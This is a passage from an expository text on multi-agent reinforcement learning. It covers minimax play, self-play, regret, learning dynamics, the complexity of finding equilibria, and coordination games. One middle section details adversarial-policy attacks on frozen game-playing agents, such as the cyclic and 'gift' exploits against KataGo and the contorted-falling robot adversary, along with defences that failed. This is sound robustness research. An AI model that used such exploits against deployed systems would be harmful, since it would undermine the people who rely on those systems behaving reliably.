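A kicker who always shoots right scores 60% of the time once the keeper has noticed, and one who always shoots left scores 30%. But a kicker who shoots left at random one time in three scores 70% of the time whichever way the keeper dives. Knowing these odds doesn't help the keeper as long as the next kick is unpredictable. The keeper can also randomise, and diving left at random one time in three holds the kicker to 70% wherever the kicker shoots.

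It is no coincidence that the two figures agree. John von Neumann proved in 1928 that they must agree in every two-player zero-sum game with finitely many choices. If x and y are the two players' policies, which may be random, and U(x, y) is the first player's expected return, the minimax theorem says that

max over x of min over y of U(x, y) = min over y of max over x of U(x, y)

The common figure is the value of the game. The two figures can differ if the players are not allowed to randomise. In this game, the kicker could then guarantee only 0.6, and the keeper could hold the kicker only to 0.9.

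Players also need to randomise when information is hidden, for much the same reason. If a poker player bets only with strong hands, opponents can fold whenever that player bets, so the player has to bluff sometimes, at moments opponents can't predict.

The theorem extends to zero-sum Markov games. *Learning Markov Games with Adversarial Opponents* (Liu, Wang and Jin, 2022) explains that each such game has a single value, and that each player has a policy that guarantees it using only the current state. The guarantee holds even if the opponent remembers everything, learns between episodes or switches policy without warning. A zero-sum player can therefore avoid the problem of non-stationarity. If the keeper drifts from diving left one time in ten to nine times in ten, the value of each kick changes, but the one-in-three kicker still scores 70% of the time without having to detect the change.

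Planning for the worst reply is much less useful when interests are only partly opposed. In the parking game, driver A can guarantee a return of 0 by always yielding, but that is a poor result against a driver who would have been willing to take turns.

### The price of the guarantee

A policy that is safe against every opponent may gain very little from a weak one. In rock-paper-scissors, with +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, choosing each action with probability 1/3 earns an average of 0 against any opponent. Suppose the opponent plays rock 50% of the time, and paper and scissors 25% each. Always playing paper then wins half the rounds and loses a quarter, for an average of 0.25. But an opponent who notices can switch to scissors and win every round.

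A player can compromise by playing paper with probability w and otherwise choosing at random. This gains an average of 0.25w per round against the weak opponent but can lose w per round against one who responds, so the possible loss is four times the expected gain. Always playing paper has a positive average score only if the player is more than 80% sure that the opponent will stay weak.

A player who keeps learning can do better than this over many rounds. Liu and colleagues imagine a 1,000-round match in which the opponent plays rock for the first half and paper for the second. An equilibrium player earns zero on average, while always playing paper would have earned 500. Known algorithms for simple repeated games like this one have low regret, meaning they earn nearly as much as the best fixed choice in hindsight. That choice always earns at least the value of the game, so over a long match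 such an algorithm is nearly as safe as equilibrium play, and it also profits from opponents with steady habits.

The combination stops working in games with many steps. Liu and colleagues construct a small Markov game in which the opponent follows a fixed rule that depends on everything that has happened in the episode. A learner that sees only the opponent's actions can keep doing worse than the best simple policy for a number of episodes that doubles with each extra step. With 50 steps, that is about 10¹⁵ episodes. The opponent's memory works as a hidden state, like the coin count in the ticket machine. If the opponent reveals its whole policy after every episode, the learner needs far fewer episodes, but they prove that the computation can still be intractable.

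These are worst cases, and real opponents may be easier to predict. *AlphaExploitem* (2026) describes an agent for two miniature versions of poker that uses earlier hands to judge its opponent. It won extra from weak opponents, including types it had not met in training, and adjusted its play when the opponent was strong. When the researchers hid the earlier hands, the agent no longer won extra from weak opponents.

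### Self-play as an approximation

Go has around 10¹⁷² possible positions, too many for anyone to compute its minimax policy. The usual substitute is self-play, in which an agent trains against copies or earlier versions of itself. Each improvement makes its opponent tougher too, so old weaknesses tend to start losing games, and training removes them. If self-play reached a policy that no opponent could beat on average, that policy would have the minimax guarantee.

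AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that mastered chess, shogi and Go, is the best-known example. Its neural network takes a position and outputs promising moves and an estimated chance of winning. A tree search uses those outputs to explore selected lines, and training then adjusts the network to better match the search's choices and the results of the self-play games. *Learning to Play* (2026) treats AlphaZero's success as proof that the earlier success of TD-Gammon, a backgammon program, was not an exception. But it lists as open questions whether self-play works as well with hidden information or beyond two-player board games.

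Idealised forms of self-play provably converge to an equilibrium, but practical forms fall short for several reasons. Learners can cycle through strategies, each beating the last, as in rock-paper-scissors. The agent also learns mostly about positions that its own style of play produces, and beating its current self is a much weaker test than withstanding every possible opponent. The search doesn't necessarily correct these weaknesses, because it uses the same network to choose which replies to examine.

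Researchers measure the shortfall as exploitability, the amount a best-responding opponent can win beyond the value of the game. The kicker who always shoots right has an exploitability of 0.1, the gap between 0.7 and 0.6. In large games, researchers freeze the policy and train a new opponent against it. If the new opponent does well, the policy has a weakness, but a poor result doesn't rule one out, because the training may have missed it.

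Ordinary matches are a poor guide to how easily an agent can be exploited. In a digital card game, *Unsound Search with Policy and Value Networks* (2026) found that agents closely matched head to head were 28 points apart against an opponent trained to beat them, though with only one training run for each. *GARIP* (2026) used the same kind of test on the Coin Game and four board games. Its modified self-play, which adds a running average as a reference, helped in games where plain self-play went in cycles. In a game where plain self-play did not cycle, it was the hardest to exploit, and the opponent trained to beat it won only a quarter of the time.

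### Opponents trained to find the weakness

*Adversarial Policies* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2019) showed how large the shortfall can be. The victims were simulated robots that other researchers had trained by self-play for at least 680 million time steps. Gleave and colleagues trained an adversary against each victim for 20 million steps while keeping the victim's policy fixed. Because the victim didn't change, they could train the adversary with a standard single-agent algorithm.

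In one game, a runner tries to get past a blocker. A normal blocker won 47% of the time, and the adversary won 86% without ever standing up. It fell to the ground in contorted positions, and the runner toppled over without being touched. The researchers then fed the runner a fixed, typical position for its opponent in place of the real one. The runner beat the adversary 99% of the time, although it did worse against the normal blocker. This showed that the adversary had been winning by affecting what the runner observed. A blocker that moved at random or lay limp won less than 1% of games, so unusual behavior alone wasn't enough to beat the runner.

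The attack was less reliable in sumo wrestling, where an adversary that falls over loses at once. The adversary knelt in the middle of the ring. One victim fell over in 88% of games while trying to tackle it, but the adversary did worse than normal opponents against the other two victims.

These robots were not especially skilled, so better players might not have such weaknesses. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* on KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program. They again trained an adversary against a frozen victim, starting with early, weak versions of KataGo and moving on to stronger ones. When planning its own moves, the adversary could use KataGo's network to predict KataGo's moves, but it could not see the network's weights.

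The first adversary won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search by getting it to pass when the adversary was ahead under the scoring rules in use. The researchers blocked this with a simple rule about passing and trained a second adversary, which exploited a more serious weakness. According to the project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, the adversary builds a small group of stones, KataGo surrounds it, and the adversary then surrounds KataGo's ring. KataGo has many chances to save the ring but doesn't take them. KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning often stays above 99% until a move before the capture.

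The strength of KataGo's search depends on its number of visits, roughly how many positions it explores before each move. At 4,096 visits, where Wang and colleagues judge it much stronger than any human, the adversary won 97.3% of 1,000 games. At ten million visits, which takes over an hour a move on good home hardware, the adversary still won 72% of 50 games. Training the adversary took about 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo.

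The adversary loses to human amateurs, who have no chance against KataGo in normal play. Strength in Go therefore can't be measured on a single scale, even at the top. The trick is also simple enough for people to learn. A Go expert on the team used it without computer help to win more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot, and won even after giving the bot a nine-stone head start. The world's top-ranked player, Shin Jin-seo, beat KataGo 2–1 in July 2026 with what seems to have been solid conventional play. But Shin received a two-stone head start and KataGo had only 20 seconds a move, as the Chinese news site 观察者网 reported in *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (2026).

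### Attempts at defence

Training a victim against one attack can leave it vulnerable to new ones. Gleave and colleagues trained the runner against the original adversary, whose win rate fell from 87% to about 10%. But a new adversary, trained against the improved runner, won at least as often as the first had, this time by tripping it. KataGo's developers began to include cyclic positions in its training in December 2022. The original attack soon stopped working, but Wang and colleagues trained the adversary further, and it then won 47% of games at 4,096 visits.

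Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences more thoroughly. The first was KataGo's own continued training on cyclic positions. The second alternated between training an attacker and training the victim to resist it, for nine rounds. The third was a new Go program that the researchers built around a vision transformer, a type of network that can relate distant parts of the board directly. KataGo's usual network combines information from small local patches, which its developer had suggested might be why it misjudged large rings.

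| Defended program | New attack | Visits per move | Attack's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | Cyclic | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Cyclic | 65,536 | 27% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | "Gift" | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Cyclic | 65,536 | 56% |
| After nine rounds | Cyclic, from the ninth attacker | 65,536 | 42% |
| After nine rounds | Cyclic, trained separately | 512 | 81% |
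| After nine rounds | Cyclic, trained separately | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | Cyclic | 65,536 | 78% |

The 27% figure comes from *Beyond the Board*, a summary of the work by the research institute FAR.AI. In the "gift" attack, KataGo gives away two stones for no reason, and a rule against repeating positions then stops it from recapturing.

The defences did make attacks harder. The separately trained attacker had almost no success against the nine-round victim when that victim searched at 4,096 visits. Yet every defended program lost often to some new attacker, and most of the attacks were variations on the ring. People find the variations about equally easy to handle, but the networks did not generalise from one to the next. The attackers also needed less training computation than their victims, with the ninth attacker using 26% as much and the separately trained one less than 5%.

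Since the vision transformer failed too, Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play itself, because an agent that plays only opponents as strong as itself may never explore such positions. In *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024) trained two networks on a million human games, with no self-play, and started them against the original adversary from positions that already contained a ring. The adversary won 70% of games against the conventional network and 24% against a network that mixed local processing with transformer layers, so design seems to matter as well. But Ju and colleagues did not train a new adversary against the mixed network, and Tseng and colleagues had found that defending against a fixed attack is relatively easy.

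In all these studies, the victim stays frozen while the attacker learns. Gleave and colleagues consider this realistic because developers of safety-critical systems usually test a model and then freeze it so that retraining cannot introduce new faults. A true minimax policy would lose nothing by staying frozen, but freezing a policy with undiscovered weaknesses gives an attacker a stationary problem and as much time as it needs to solve it. Tseng and colleagues suggest that the victim could keep learning while attackers probe it. This would make the attacker's experience out of date, along with the tests the victim had passed.

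## Agents that learn from each other: cycles, chaos and limits

If attacker and victim both keep learning, neither has a fixed target. In some games they eventually settle at a Nash equilibrium, but in others they circle it, drift away from it, or move so irregularly that nobody can predict their policies far ahead.

### Fictitious play

Fictitious play, which George Brown proposed around 1950, is one of the oldest learning rules for games. Each player counts how often the opponent has chosen each action, assumes that the opponent picks at random with those frequencies, and plays the best response. The rule treats the opponent as stationary, which is wrong if the opponent is using the same rule.

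In matching pennies, two players each show heads or tails. The matcher wins a point from the other player if the coins agree and loses a point if they differ. At the only equilibrium, both choose at random with even odds. Suppose both use fictitious play, start with heads, and repeat their last action whenever the counts tie. The matcher then plays heads 3 times, tails 10 times, heads 18 times, tails 26 times and heads 34 times. At the end of each run, heads make up 100%, 23%, 68%, 37% and 60% of the matcher's record, so the swings around 50% shrink.

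Julia Robinson proved in *An Iterative Method of Solving a Game* (1951) that the frequencies of the players' actions approach equilibrium in every two-player zero-sum game with finitely many actions. Her theorem applies to long-run frequencies, not to the play at any moment. The matcher shows heads 34 times in a row even as its overall frequencies approach half heads and half tails, and an opponent who noticed the streak could win nearly all of those rounds.

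Outside zero-sum games, even the record of past play may never settle. *Some Topics in Two-Person Games* (Lloyd Shapley, 1964) gives an example that amounts to rock-paper-scissors with 1 point for a win and 0 for a loss or a tie. At equilibrium, both players choose each action a third of the time. Suppose instead that both use fictitious play, and that A is playing rock and B is playing paper. B wins until paper dominates A's count of B's moves, and A switches to scissors. A then wins until B switches to rock, and the cycle continues.

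Each winning spell has to outweigh the whole record so far, so the spells keep getting longer. Each one eventually lasts about 1.47 times as long as the one before. After six spells the players are back to rock against paper, and each cycle takes about ten times as long as the last. However long they play, the share of rock in a player's record swings between about 13% and 59%. Neither player is worse off, because they have stopped tying and so share a full point every round, compared with two-thirds of a point at equilibrium.

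Dozens of other learning rules have similar gaps. According to *Nash-convergence of Game Dynamics and Complexity* (Biggar, Papadimitriou and Piliouras, 2026), the convergence proofs for these rules typically cover only games with special structure. These include two-player zero-sum games, two-player games in which one side has only two actions, and potential games, where a single function tracks what each player gains by changing its policy.

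### Gradient learning in matching pennies

Fictitious play jumps from one action to another, whereas a gradient learner changes its probabilities a little at a time, in the direction that increases its payoff fastest. In matching pennies, if the matcher plays heads with probability ½ + x and the opponent plays heads with probability ½ + y, the matcher's average payoff is 4xy and the opponent's is −4xy.

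The matcher's payoff rises by 4y for each unit of x, and the opponent's falls by 4x for each unit of y. With a step size of 0.025, and both players updating at once, the rules are

x ← x + 0.1y

y ← y − 0.1x

After one step, the squared distance from equilibrium is

(x + 0.1y)² + (y − 0.1x)² = 1.01(x² + y²)

because the terms in xy cancel. Each step therefore multiplies the distance by √1.01, or about 1.005, and 100 steps multiply it by about 1.64. The players also go round the equilibrium about once every 63 steps. If they start at a distance of 0.1, they reach 0.5 after about 324 steps, and soon one of them is playing heads or tails every time. From then on they chase each other around the edge of the range of possible policies.

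Halving the step size slows the outward drift but doesn't reverse it. The players then need 200 steps to circle as far as before, and their distance from equilibrium grows by a factor of 1.28 instead of 1.64. With infinitely small steps, they would circle at a constant distance. If the opponent instead waits for the matcher's new x before updating, x² + y² + 0.1xy never changes, so the players circle without spiralling outwards or reaching equilibrium.

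### Averages and variable learning rates

In *Nash Convergence of Gradient Dynamics in General-Sum Games* (2000), Singh, Kearns and Mansour studied two agents with two actions each, in the limit of infinitely small steps. They showed that either the policies converge to a Nash equilibrium, or each agent's average payoff approaches what it would earn at one. In matching pennies, the payoff 4xy is positive for half of each circle and negative for the other half, so it averages zero. That may be enough for an agent that cares only about its long-run total, but the result doesn't help predict what the agents will do next.

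In *Multiagent Learning Using a Variable Learning Rate* (2002), Bowling and Veloso made the policies themselves converge. Their agents take small steps when winning and large steps when losing, a principle they call "win or learn fast". An agent is winning if it earns more than an equilibrium policy would earn against the opponent's current policy. In matching pennies an equilibrium policy always earns zero, so the matcher is winning whenever 4xy is positive.

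Suppose the losing player's steps are twice as large as the winner's. In each quarter of the circle, one player is winning and moves more slowly, so the loser corrects course before the winner has gone as far as it otherwise would. With very small steps, the distance from equilibrium shrinks by a factor of √½ each quarter-turn, so a full turn cuts it to a quarter. With step sizes of 0.025 and 0.0125, the outward drift offsets some of this shrinkage, but each full turn still cuts the distance to about 0.31 of its previous value.

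The proofs by Bowling and Veloso and by Singh and colleagues apply only to two agents with two actions each. Both also assume that an agent can calculate how its payoff changes with its policy, which requires information about the opponent's current policy. The variable-rate agent also needs an equilibrium to compare itself with. For practical use, Bowling and Veloso replaced that equilibrium with the agent's own average past policy. They tested this version on larger games but did not prove that it converges.

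### Q-learning and chaos

Q-learning needs less information. In a repeated game, a basic Q-learner estimates what each action earns, like the driver at the bridge. It usually takes the action with the highest estimate and occasionally tries one at random. Wunder, Littman and Babes analysed an idealised version in *Classes of Multiagent Q-learning Dynamics with ε-greedy Exploration* (2010), and sorted two-player, two-action games by how the learners behave. Coordination games are the easy case, because once both learners prefer matching actions, their rewards confirm their estimates and their preferences stay the same.

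Suppose two players in a prisoner's dilemma earn 3 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect, while a lone defector earns 5 and a lone cooperator earns nothing. Defecting is better whatever the other player does, so mutual defection is the only equilibrium. Surprisingly, Wunder and colleagues found two classes of games like this in which Q-learners, from some starting points, earn more on average than they would at equilibrium.

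Out-of-date estimates can produce this effect. Suppose both players are defecting, but each still values cooperation at 2 because of earlier rewards. Their estimates for defection fall towards 1. When those drop below 2, both switch to cooperation at about the same time and start earning 3. Eventually, random experiments with defection earn 5 often enough that one player switches back, and cooperation breaks down. The players do better than at equilibrium because they rarely update their estimates for the action they aren't taking.

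Cycles are predictable, but learning can also produce chaos. In *Chaos in Learning a Simple Two-Person Game* (2002), Sato, Akiyama and Farmer studied two players who learn rock-paper-scissors by gradually shifting towards the actions that have earned more. If a tie is worth nothing to either player, their policies follow regular paths. If a tie benefits one player at the other's expense, the game is still zero-sum, but from some starting points the paths are chaotic, meaning tiny differences between starting points grow exponentially.

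For example, if the gap between two nearly identical pairs of learners doubles every 20 rounds, a difference of one part in a million grows about a millionfold in 400 rounds. An observer who knew both learning rules exactly, but the starting policies only to six decimal places, could not predict play beyond about 400 rounds. Sato and colleagues concluded that economists should be cautious about assuming that real people will learn to play a Nash equilibrium.

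### What low regret guarantees

Since policies may never settle, much of the theory asks for something weaker, which is that a learner should have little regret. If the learner plays aₜ in round t, the opponent plays bₜ, and u is the learner's payoff, then its regret after T rounds is

max over a of Σ u(a, bₜ) − Σ u(aₜ, bₜ)

A learner has low regret if this total, divided by T, shrinks towards zero. Fictitious play doesn't achieve this against every opponent, because an opponent who knows the rule can predict every action, so a low-regret learner has to randomise. The standard method, called Hedge, gives each action a weight that grows exponentially with the payoff it would have earned so far, and chooses each action with probability proportional to its weight. With n actions and payoffs between 0 and 1, a well-tuned version has an expected regret of at most √(T ln n / 2), however the opponent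 behaves. For three actions and 10,000 rounds, that is about 74 points, or less than a hundredth of a point per round.

*Hardness of Independent Learning and Sparse Equilibrium Computation in Markov Games* (Foster, Golowich and Kakade, 2023) explains that if players repeat a one-shot game and each has low regret, their average joint play approaches a coarse correlated equilibrium. This is a probability distribution over all players' joint actions such that no player could gain, on average, by ignoring it and committing to one fixed action in advance.

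The two drivers competing for a parking space show how a coarse correlated equilibrium differs from a Nash equilibrium. If a coin toss decides who goes and who yields, each driver averages half a point. A driver who ignored the toss would average −4 by always going and 0 by always yielding, so neither gains by opting out. The coin toss is therefore a coarse correlated equilibrium, although the drivers could not produce it by randomising independently. Another example is choosing with equal probability among the six combinations in Shapley's game that have a winner. Each player then averages half a point per round, compared with a third of a point for a fixed action.

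Every Nash equilibrium is also a coarse correlated equilibrium, including the one in which the drivers earn nothing and crash once in a hundred meetings. Low regret does not determine which coarse correlated equilibrium the players approach. It guarantees more in two-player zero-sum games, where the players' average policies approach a Nash equilibrium, although their current policies can still cycle.

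### Regret when the opponent reacts

At the bridge, the driver who always waited had no regret, but only because waiting had made the other driver bolder. Policy regret accounts for this by comparing the learner's return with what a different policy would have earned if the opponent had reacted to it from the start. Always going would have earned a total of 670 points on average over 100 crossings, so the driver who always waited has a policy regret of 670.

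Low policy regret is much harder to achieve. In *Learning in Markov Games with Adaptive Adversaries*, Nguyen-Tang and Arora (2024) proved that against an opponent with unlimited memory, any learner's policy regret can grow in proportion to the number of episodes. For example, an opponent might be generous forever after one opening move and hostile forever after the other. If nothing reveals which opening is which, a learner that guesses wrong can never recover, however much it learns later.

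Limiting the opponent's memory is not enough. If the opponent's response rule can change between episodes, the number of episodes a learner needs can still grow exponentially with episode length, even if the opponent ignores the learner completely. An opponent with a short memory and a fixed rule can also be difficult, because its responses to different policies may be unrelated, so the learner has to try each policy separately. With ten states, two actions and five steps per episode, there are 2⁵⁰ deterministic policies, or about 10¹⁵.

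Nguyen-Tang and Arora found efficient algorithms for opponents who are also consistent, meaning they respond similarly to similar policies. With these algorithms, policy regret grows only with the square root of the number of episodes, so playing 100 times as many episodes cuts the average regret per episode to a tenth. Tit-for-tat players and cautious drivers may well behave consistently, but an opponent trying to mislead the learner has no reason to.

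Keeping even ordinary regret low can be infeasible in games with many steps. Liu and colleagues' hard example in the previous section used an opponent with a fixed rule and a long memory. They proved a similar result for an opponent with no memory, who secretly picks one of a few simple policies at random before each episode. With H policies and H steps per episode, a learner may need a number of episodes exponential in H, because the episode can end before the learner works out which policy it faces.

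### Why no rule reaches equilibrium in every game

A learning rule is uncoupled if a player's adjustments do not depend on the other players' payoffs. Fictitious play and Q-learning are both uncoupled, as is most learning in practice, since agents seldom know what others want. Hart and Mas-Colell's *Uncoupled Dynamics Do Not Lead to Nash Equilibrium* (2003) considers smooth, deterministic rules in continuous time that depend only on the players' current policies, and proves that no uncoupled rule of this kind converges to a Nash equilibrium in every game. The counterexamples need only three players with two actions each.

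Hart and Mas-Colell later showed that the result need not hold if players can choose at random and have a short memory. For instance, each player could repeat their action if no one changed actions between the last two rounds and they have no better response, and otherwise choose at random. If the game has an equilibrium without randomisation, the players will eventually reach one and stay there. But this is closer to blind search than to learning. With ten players, four actions each and a single such equilibrium, the chance that random choices produce it in a given round is about one in a million.

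Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues dropped the uncoupled condition in *An Impossibility Theorem in Game Dynamics* (2023). They found a two-player game with three actions each in which no continuous rule, however hard to compute, leads from every starting point to the Nash equilibria and has exactly those equilibria as its destinations. However, Biggar and colleagues point out that the game is highly degenerate, meaning that it depends on numerical coincidences in the payoffs. Almost all games lack such coincidences, and for those a convergent rule always exists.

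One such rule simply moves everyone's policies straight towards a chosen equilibrium of the game, slowing to a halt if another equilibrium lies on the way. But its designer has to find the equilibria first. Biggar and colleagues conjecture that no rule for non-degenerate games can both converge and be quick to compute at each step unless finding an equilibrium is itself easy. They proved versions of this for three families of rules, under standard assumptions about computation. The general conjecture is harder to prove partly because a rule with quick steps might take exponentially many of them, so its existence wouldn't immediately give a fast way to find an equilibrium.

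### How hard equilibria are to find

A learning process that quickly reached equilibrium in every game would also be a fast algorithm for computing equilibria. Computer scientists have strong evidence that no such algorithm exists, involving a class of problems called PPAD. The standard example of a PPAD problem is End of a Line, in which an enormous collection of points is joined into lines. Each point has at most one predecessor and one successor, and two small circuits compute the neighbours of any point. Given one end of a line, the task is to find another end.

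Every line with a start also has an end, so a solution always exists. Following the line would find it, but if each point is described by 100 bits, the line could have up to 2¹⁰⁰ points. Similarly, Nash proved that every finite game has an equilibrium, but his proof doesn't give a quick way to find one. Daskalakis, Goldberg and Papadimitriou proved in *The Complexity of Computing a Nash Equilibrium* (2005) that the problem of finding one is PPAD-complete for games with four or more players. A fast method for this problem would therefore give a fast method for every problem in PPAD, including End of a Line. Later work extended the result to two players.

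Computer scientists call an algorithm fast if its running time grows at most polynomially with the size of the problem, and P is the class of problems with such algorithms. If P and PPAD differ, as most researchers believe, no fast algorithm finds equilibria in all games. In *Settling the Complexity of Computing Approximate Two-Player Nash Equilibria*, Rubinstein (2017) argues that if a central, specially designed algorithm can't find an equilibrium, separate learning agents pursuing their own interests are even less likely to reach one.

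This argument concerns the worst case. Two-player zero-sum games have fast algorithms, and many other games are easy in practice. Agents might also settle for an approximate equilibrium, in which nobody can gain more than a small amount by switching strategies. For two players with n actions each, an algorithm by Lipton, Markakis and Mehta finds one in time n^O(log n). This is much faster than exponential time but still slow, since n^(log₂ n) is about 10³⁰ for 1,000 actions. Rubinstein proved that no algorithm can be much faster, assuming that End of a Line takes nearly exponential time.

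Lowering the standard much further doesn't necessarily make a solution easier to compute. In *The computational intractability of not worst-responding*, Ahunbay, Goldberg and colleagues (2026) asked only that each player avoid its worst possible response to the others. They found that any solution concept with this guarantee is as intractable as an equilibrium in which nobody randomises.

In one-shot games, agents can easily reach coarse correlated equilibria through low-regret learning. One could treat a Markov game as a large one-shot game with each policy as an action, but the number of policies makes that impractical. Foster and colleagues proved that, if P and PPAD differ, no polynomial-time algorithm can give both agents low regret in every two-player Markov game when their policies depend only on the current state. For three agents whose policies can use the whole history, the result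 needs the slightly stronger assumption that fast randomised algorithms can't solve all of PPAD.

Both results hold even if the agents know the rules of the game and a central controller chooses all their policies. The proof converts a one-shot game into a Markov game in which the players meet repeatedly. If training produced only a modest number of policy combinations, a player could watch the early steps of an episode, work out which combination was in use, and respond to it. Low regret requires that a player gain little by doing this, which in this construction happens only if the players are already close to a Nash equilibrium of the original game. Achieving low regret for every player would therefore provide a fast way to find such an equilibrium.

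Foster and colleagues proved, without any assumption about computation, that agents who don't know the game may need a number of episodes exponential in the number of players. Some existing algorithms find coarse correlated equilibria in Markov games efficiently, but they need a shared source of random numbers, such as the coin in the parking example, and don't give each agent low regret during learning.

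Yorulmaz, Aydın and Başar (2026), in *Independent Reinforcement Learning in Discounted Markov Games*, showed what agents can still achieve without shared randomness. Each agent in their method uses only its own feedback. After T episodes of H steps, the error is at most proportional to T^(−3/(3H+1)). Cutting this limit to a tenth takes about 22 times as many episodes in a one-step game and about 20 billion times as many in a ten-step game. Discounting lets the agents ignore steps that are distant enough, which reduces the total time to between polynomial and exponential. Yorulmaz and colleagues also proved that, under the same assumption about End of a Line that Rubinstein used, no polynomial-time method exists for this task at high accuracy.

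### After the Exponential Time Hypothesis

That assumption has a name, "ETH for PPAD", that now sounds alarming. The original Exponential Time Hypothesis, or ETH, concerned 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false values satisfies a logical formula built from three-term clauses. According to ETH, every algorithm for 3-SAT with n variables needs at least 2^(cn) steps for some constant c above zero. In October 2026, OpenAI published an algorithm that refutes this. Its running time, which Lance Fortnow gives in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), is about

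2^O(n log log n / √(log n))

The exponent grows slightly more slowly than n, which is enough to break ETH.

ETH for PPAD is a separate assumption about End of a Line. A 3-SAT formula of roughly the same size can express the task of finding an end, so the new algorithm speeds that up too. But ETH for PPAD, as Rubinstein states it, requires only 2^Ω̃(n) steps, where n is the size of the circuits and the tilde allows the exponent to be smaller than n by a factor of some power of log n. The new exponent is larger than n / log n, which is within that margin. The refutation therefore does not contradict this assumption, though it would contradict a stricter version with no margin. *Hardness Amplification for Approximate Nash Equilibrium with Constantly Many Players* and *On the Limits of Anonymity in Equilibrium Computation*, both from October 2026, state the assumption with the same kind of margin.

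Some results about equilibria do rely on ETH itself. One is about finding an approximate equilibrium with nearly the highest total payoff, rather than just any approximate equilibrium. Another, from Golowich's *The Fine-Grained Complexity of Approximate Nash Equilibrium and Free Games* (2026), is a bound for free games, in which a referee asks two cooperating players independently chosen questions. The paper's main bound, on approximate Nash equilibria, instead relies on ETH for PPAD and a further conjecture.

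The results that relied on ETH are now unproven, but they may still be true. Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026), in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, showed that many such bounds still hold with slightly smaller exponents under the Satisfiability Hypothesis, an older and weaker assumption that the new algorithm doesn't refute.

| Hardness result | What it assumes | Effect of the refutation |
|---|---|---|
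| No fast algorithm finds Nash equilibria in all games | P and PPAD differ | None |
| No fast algorithm gives both agents low regret in two-player Markov games (Foster and colleagues) | P and PPAD differ | None |
| Learning an unknown Markov game can take exponentially many episodes (Foster and colleagues) | Nothing about computation | None |
| Approximate two-player equilibria take more than polynomial time (Rubinstein) | ETH for PPAD | Survives because of the margin |
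| Independent learners cannot reach high accuracy in polynomial time (Yorulmaz and colleagues) | ETH for PPAD | Survives because of the margin |
| Approximate equilibria with nearly the best total payoff take more than polynomial time | ETH | Needs a new assumption, such as the Satisfiability Hypothesis |

Whether P and PPAD differ is still an open question. A proof that they differ would also prove that P and NP differ, because a fast method for NP problems would also find ends of lines quickly. P versus NP was still open on 3 December 2026, when Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026) called it the biggest open problem in mathematics and advised readers not to expect AI to settle it soon.

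## Partners with shared interests: coordination and unfamiliar teammates

An equilibrium is much easier to find when agents have identical returns. In a small game with a known payoff table, they can look for the largest entry, and that combination of actions is always a Nash equilibrium. But agents often have to learn the payoffs by trial, or choose their actions separately. Each then faces a partner whose policy is still changing, as a rival's would be, and may draw the wrong conclusions from that partner even though their returns are identical.

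### The Stag Hunt

In the Stag Hunt, two hunters each choose to hunt either a stag, which they can catch only together, or a hare, which either can catch alone. The entries are one hunter's payoffs.

| | Partner hunts stag | Partner hunts hare |
|---|---|---|
| **Hunt stag** | 4 | 0 |
| **Hunt hare** | 3 | 2 |

Both hunters do best when they hunt stag together, and neither can gain by switching to hare alone. The game is still not strictly common-interest, because a hunter who switches earns 3 while the partner earns nothing.

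If the partner hunts stag with probability p, stag is worth 4p on average and hare is worth 3p + 2(1 − p) = 2 + p. Stag is the better choice only if p is above 2/3. Suppose both hunters are new and choose at random, so p is 0.5. Stag is then worth 2 on average and hare 2.5, so both start to favour hare. By the time p has fallen to 0.2, stag is worth 0.8 and hare 2.2. Each hunter's learning has given the other a stronger reason to hunt hare, and they end up with 2 each instead of 4. If p had started at 0.8, stag would have been worth 3.2 and hare 2.8, and the same learning rule would have led them both to hunt stag.

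Both outcomes are Nash equilibria. Game theorists call hunting stag together payoff-dominant, because it gives everyone a higher payoff, and hunting hare risk-dominant, because it is the better choice against a partner who is equally likely to hunt either.

Cooperation is more fragile in larger groups. Suppose the stag takes ten hunters, and hunting hare gives a reward of 3 if all the others hunt stag and 2 otherwise. Stag is the better choice only if the chance that all nine others hunt it is above 2/3. If each of them intends to hunt stag but tries hare 5% of the time as an experiment, that chance is only 63%, so hare is better. Matignon, Laurent and Le Fort-Piat (2012), in *Independent reinforcement learners in cooperative Markov games*, call this the alter-exploration problem. An agent that adapts too quickly to its teammates' experiments can spoil a good policy, and its own adjustment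 then disturbs the others.

### The climbing game

Random play can be even more misleading when mistakes bring large penalties. *The Dynamics of Reinforcement Learning in Cooperative Multiagent Systems* (Claus and Boutilier, 1998) introduced the climbing game, in which two agents each choose a, b or c and both receive the payoff in the table. The table also gives each action's average payoff against a partner who chooses at random.

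| | Column plays a | Column plays b | Column plays c | Average for the row agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Row plays a** | 11 | −30 | 0 | −6.33 |
| **Row plays b** | −30 | 7 | 6 | −5.67 |
| **Row plays c** | 0 | 0 | 5 | 1.67 |
| **Average for the column agent** | −6.33 | −7.67 | 3.67 | |

The best joint action is for both agents to play a, but a looks like the worst choice to the row agent and the second worst to the column agent. Both prefer c, which never brings a penalty. For a to become the row agent's best action, the column agent would have to play it more than 61% of the time, assuming it split its other choices evenly between b and c.

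The agents move on from c. While the column agent keeps playing c, the row agent discovers that b earns 6 instead of 5. Once the row agent moves to b, the column agent finds that b earns 7 instead of 6. Claus and Boutilier saw learners climb in this way from 5 to 6 to 7, and then stop. An agent loses 30 if it tries a when its partner plays b, so they can reach 11 only if both switch to a at about the same time.

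Claus and Boutilier argued that Q-learners in such games almost surely settle on an equilibrium if exploration declines in the right way, though not necessarily on the best one. They also tested agents that observed their partner's actions and learned a separate value for each combination of actions. In the bridge example, separating results in this way kept the estimates correct while the other driver changed. In these games it gave little advantage, because the agents still weighted those values by how often their partner had played each action. An agent could know that playing a together was worth 11 and still avoid a because its partner rarely played it.

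### Choosing between equilibria

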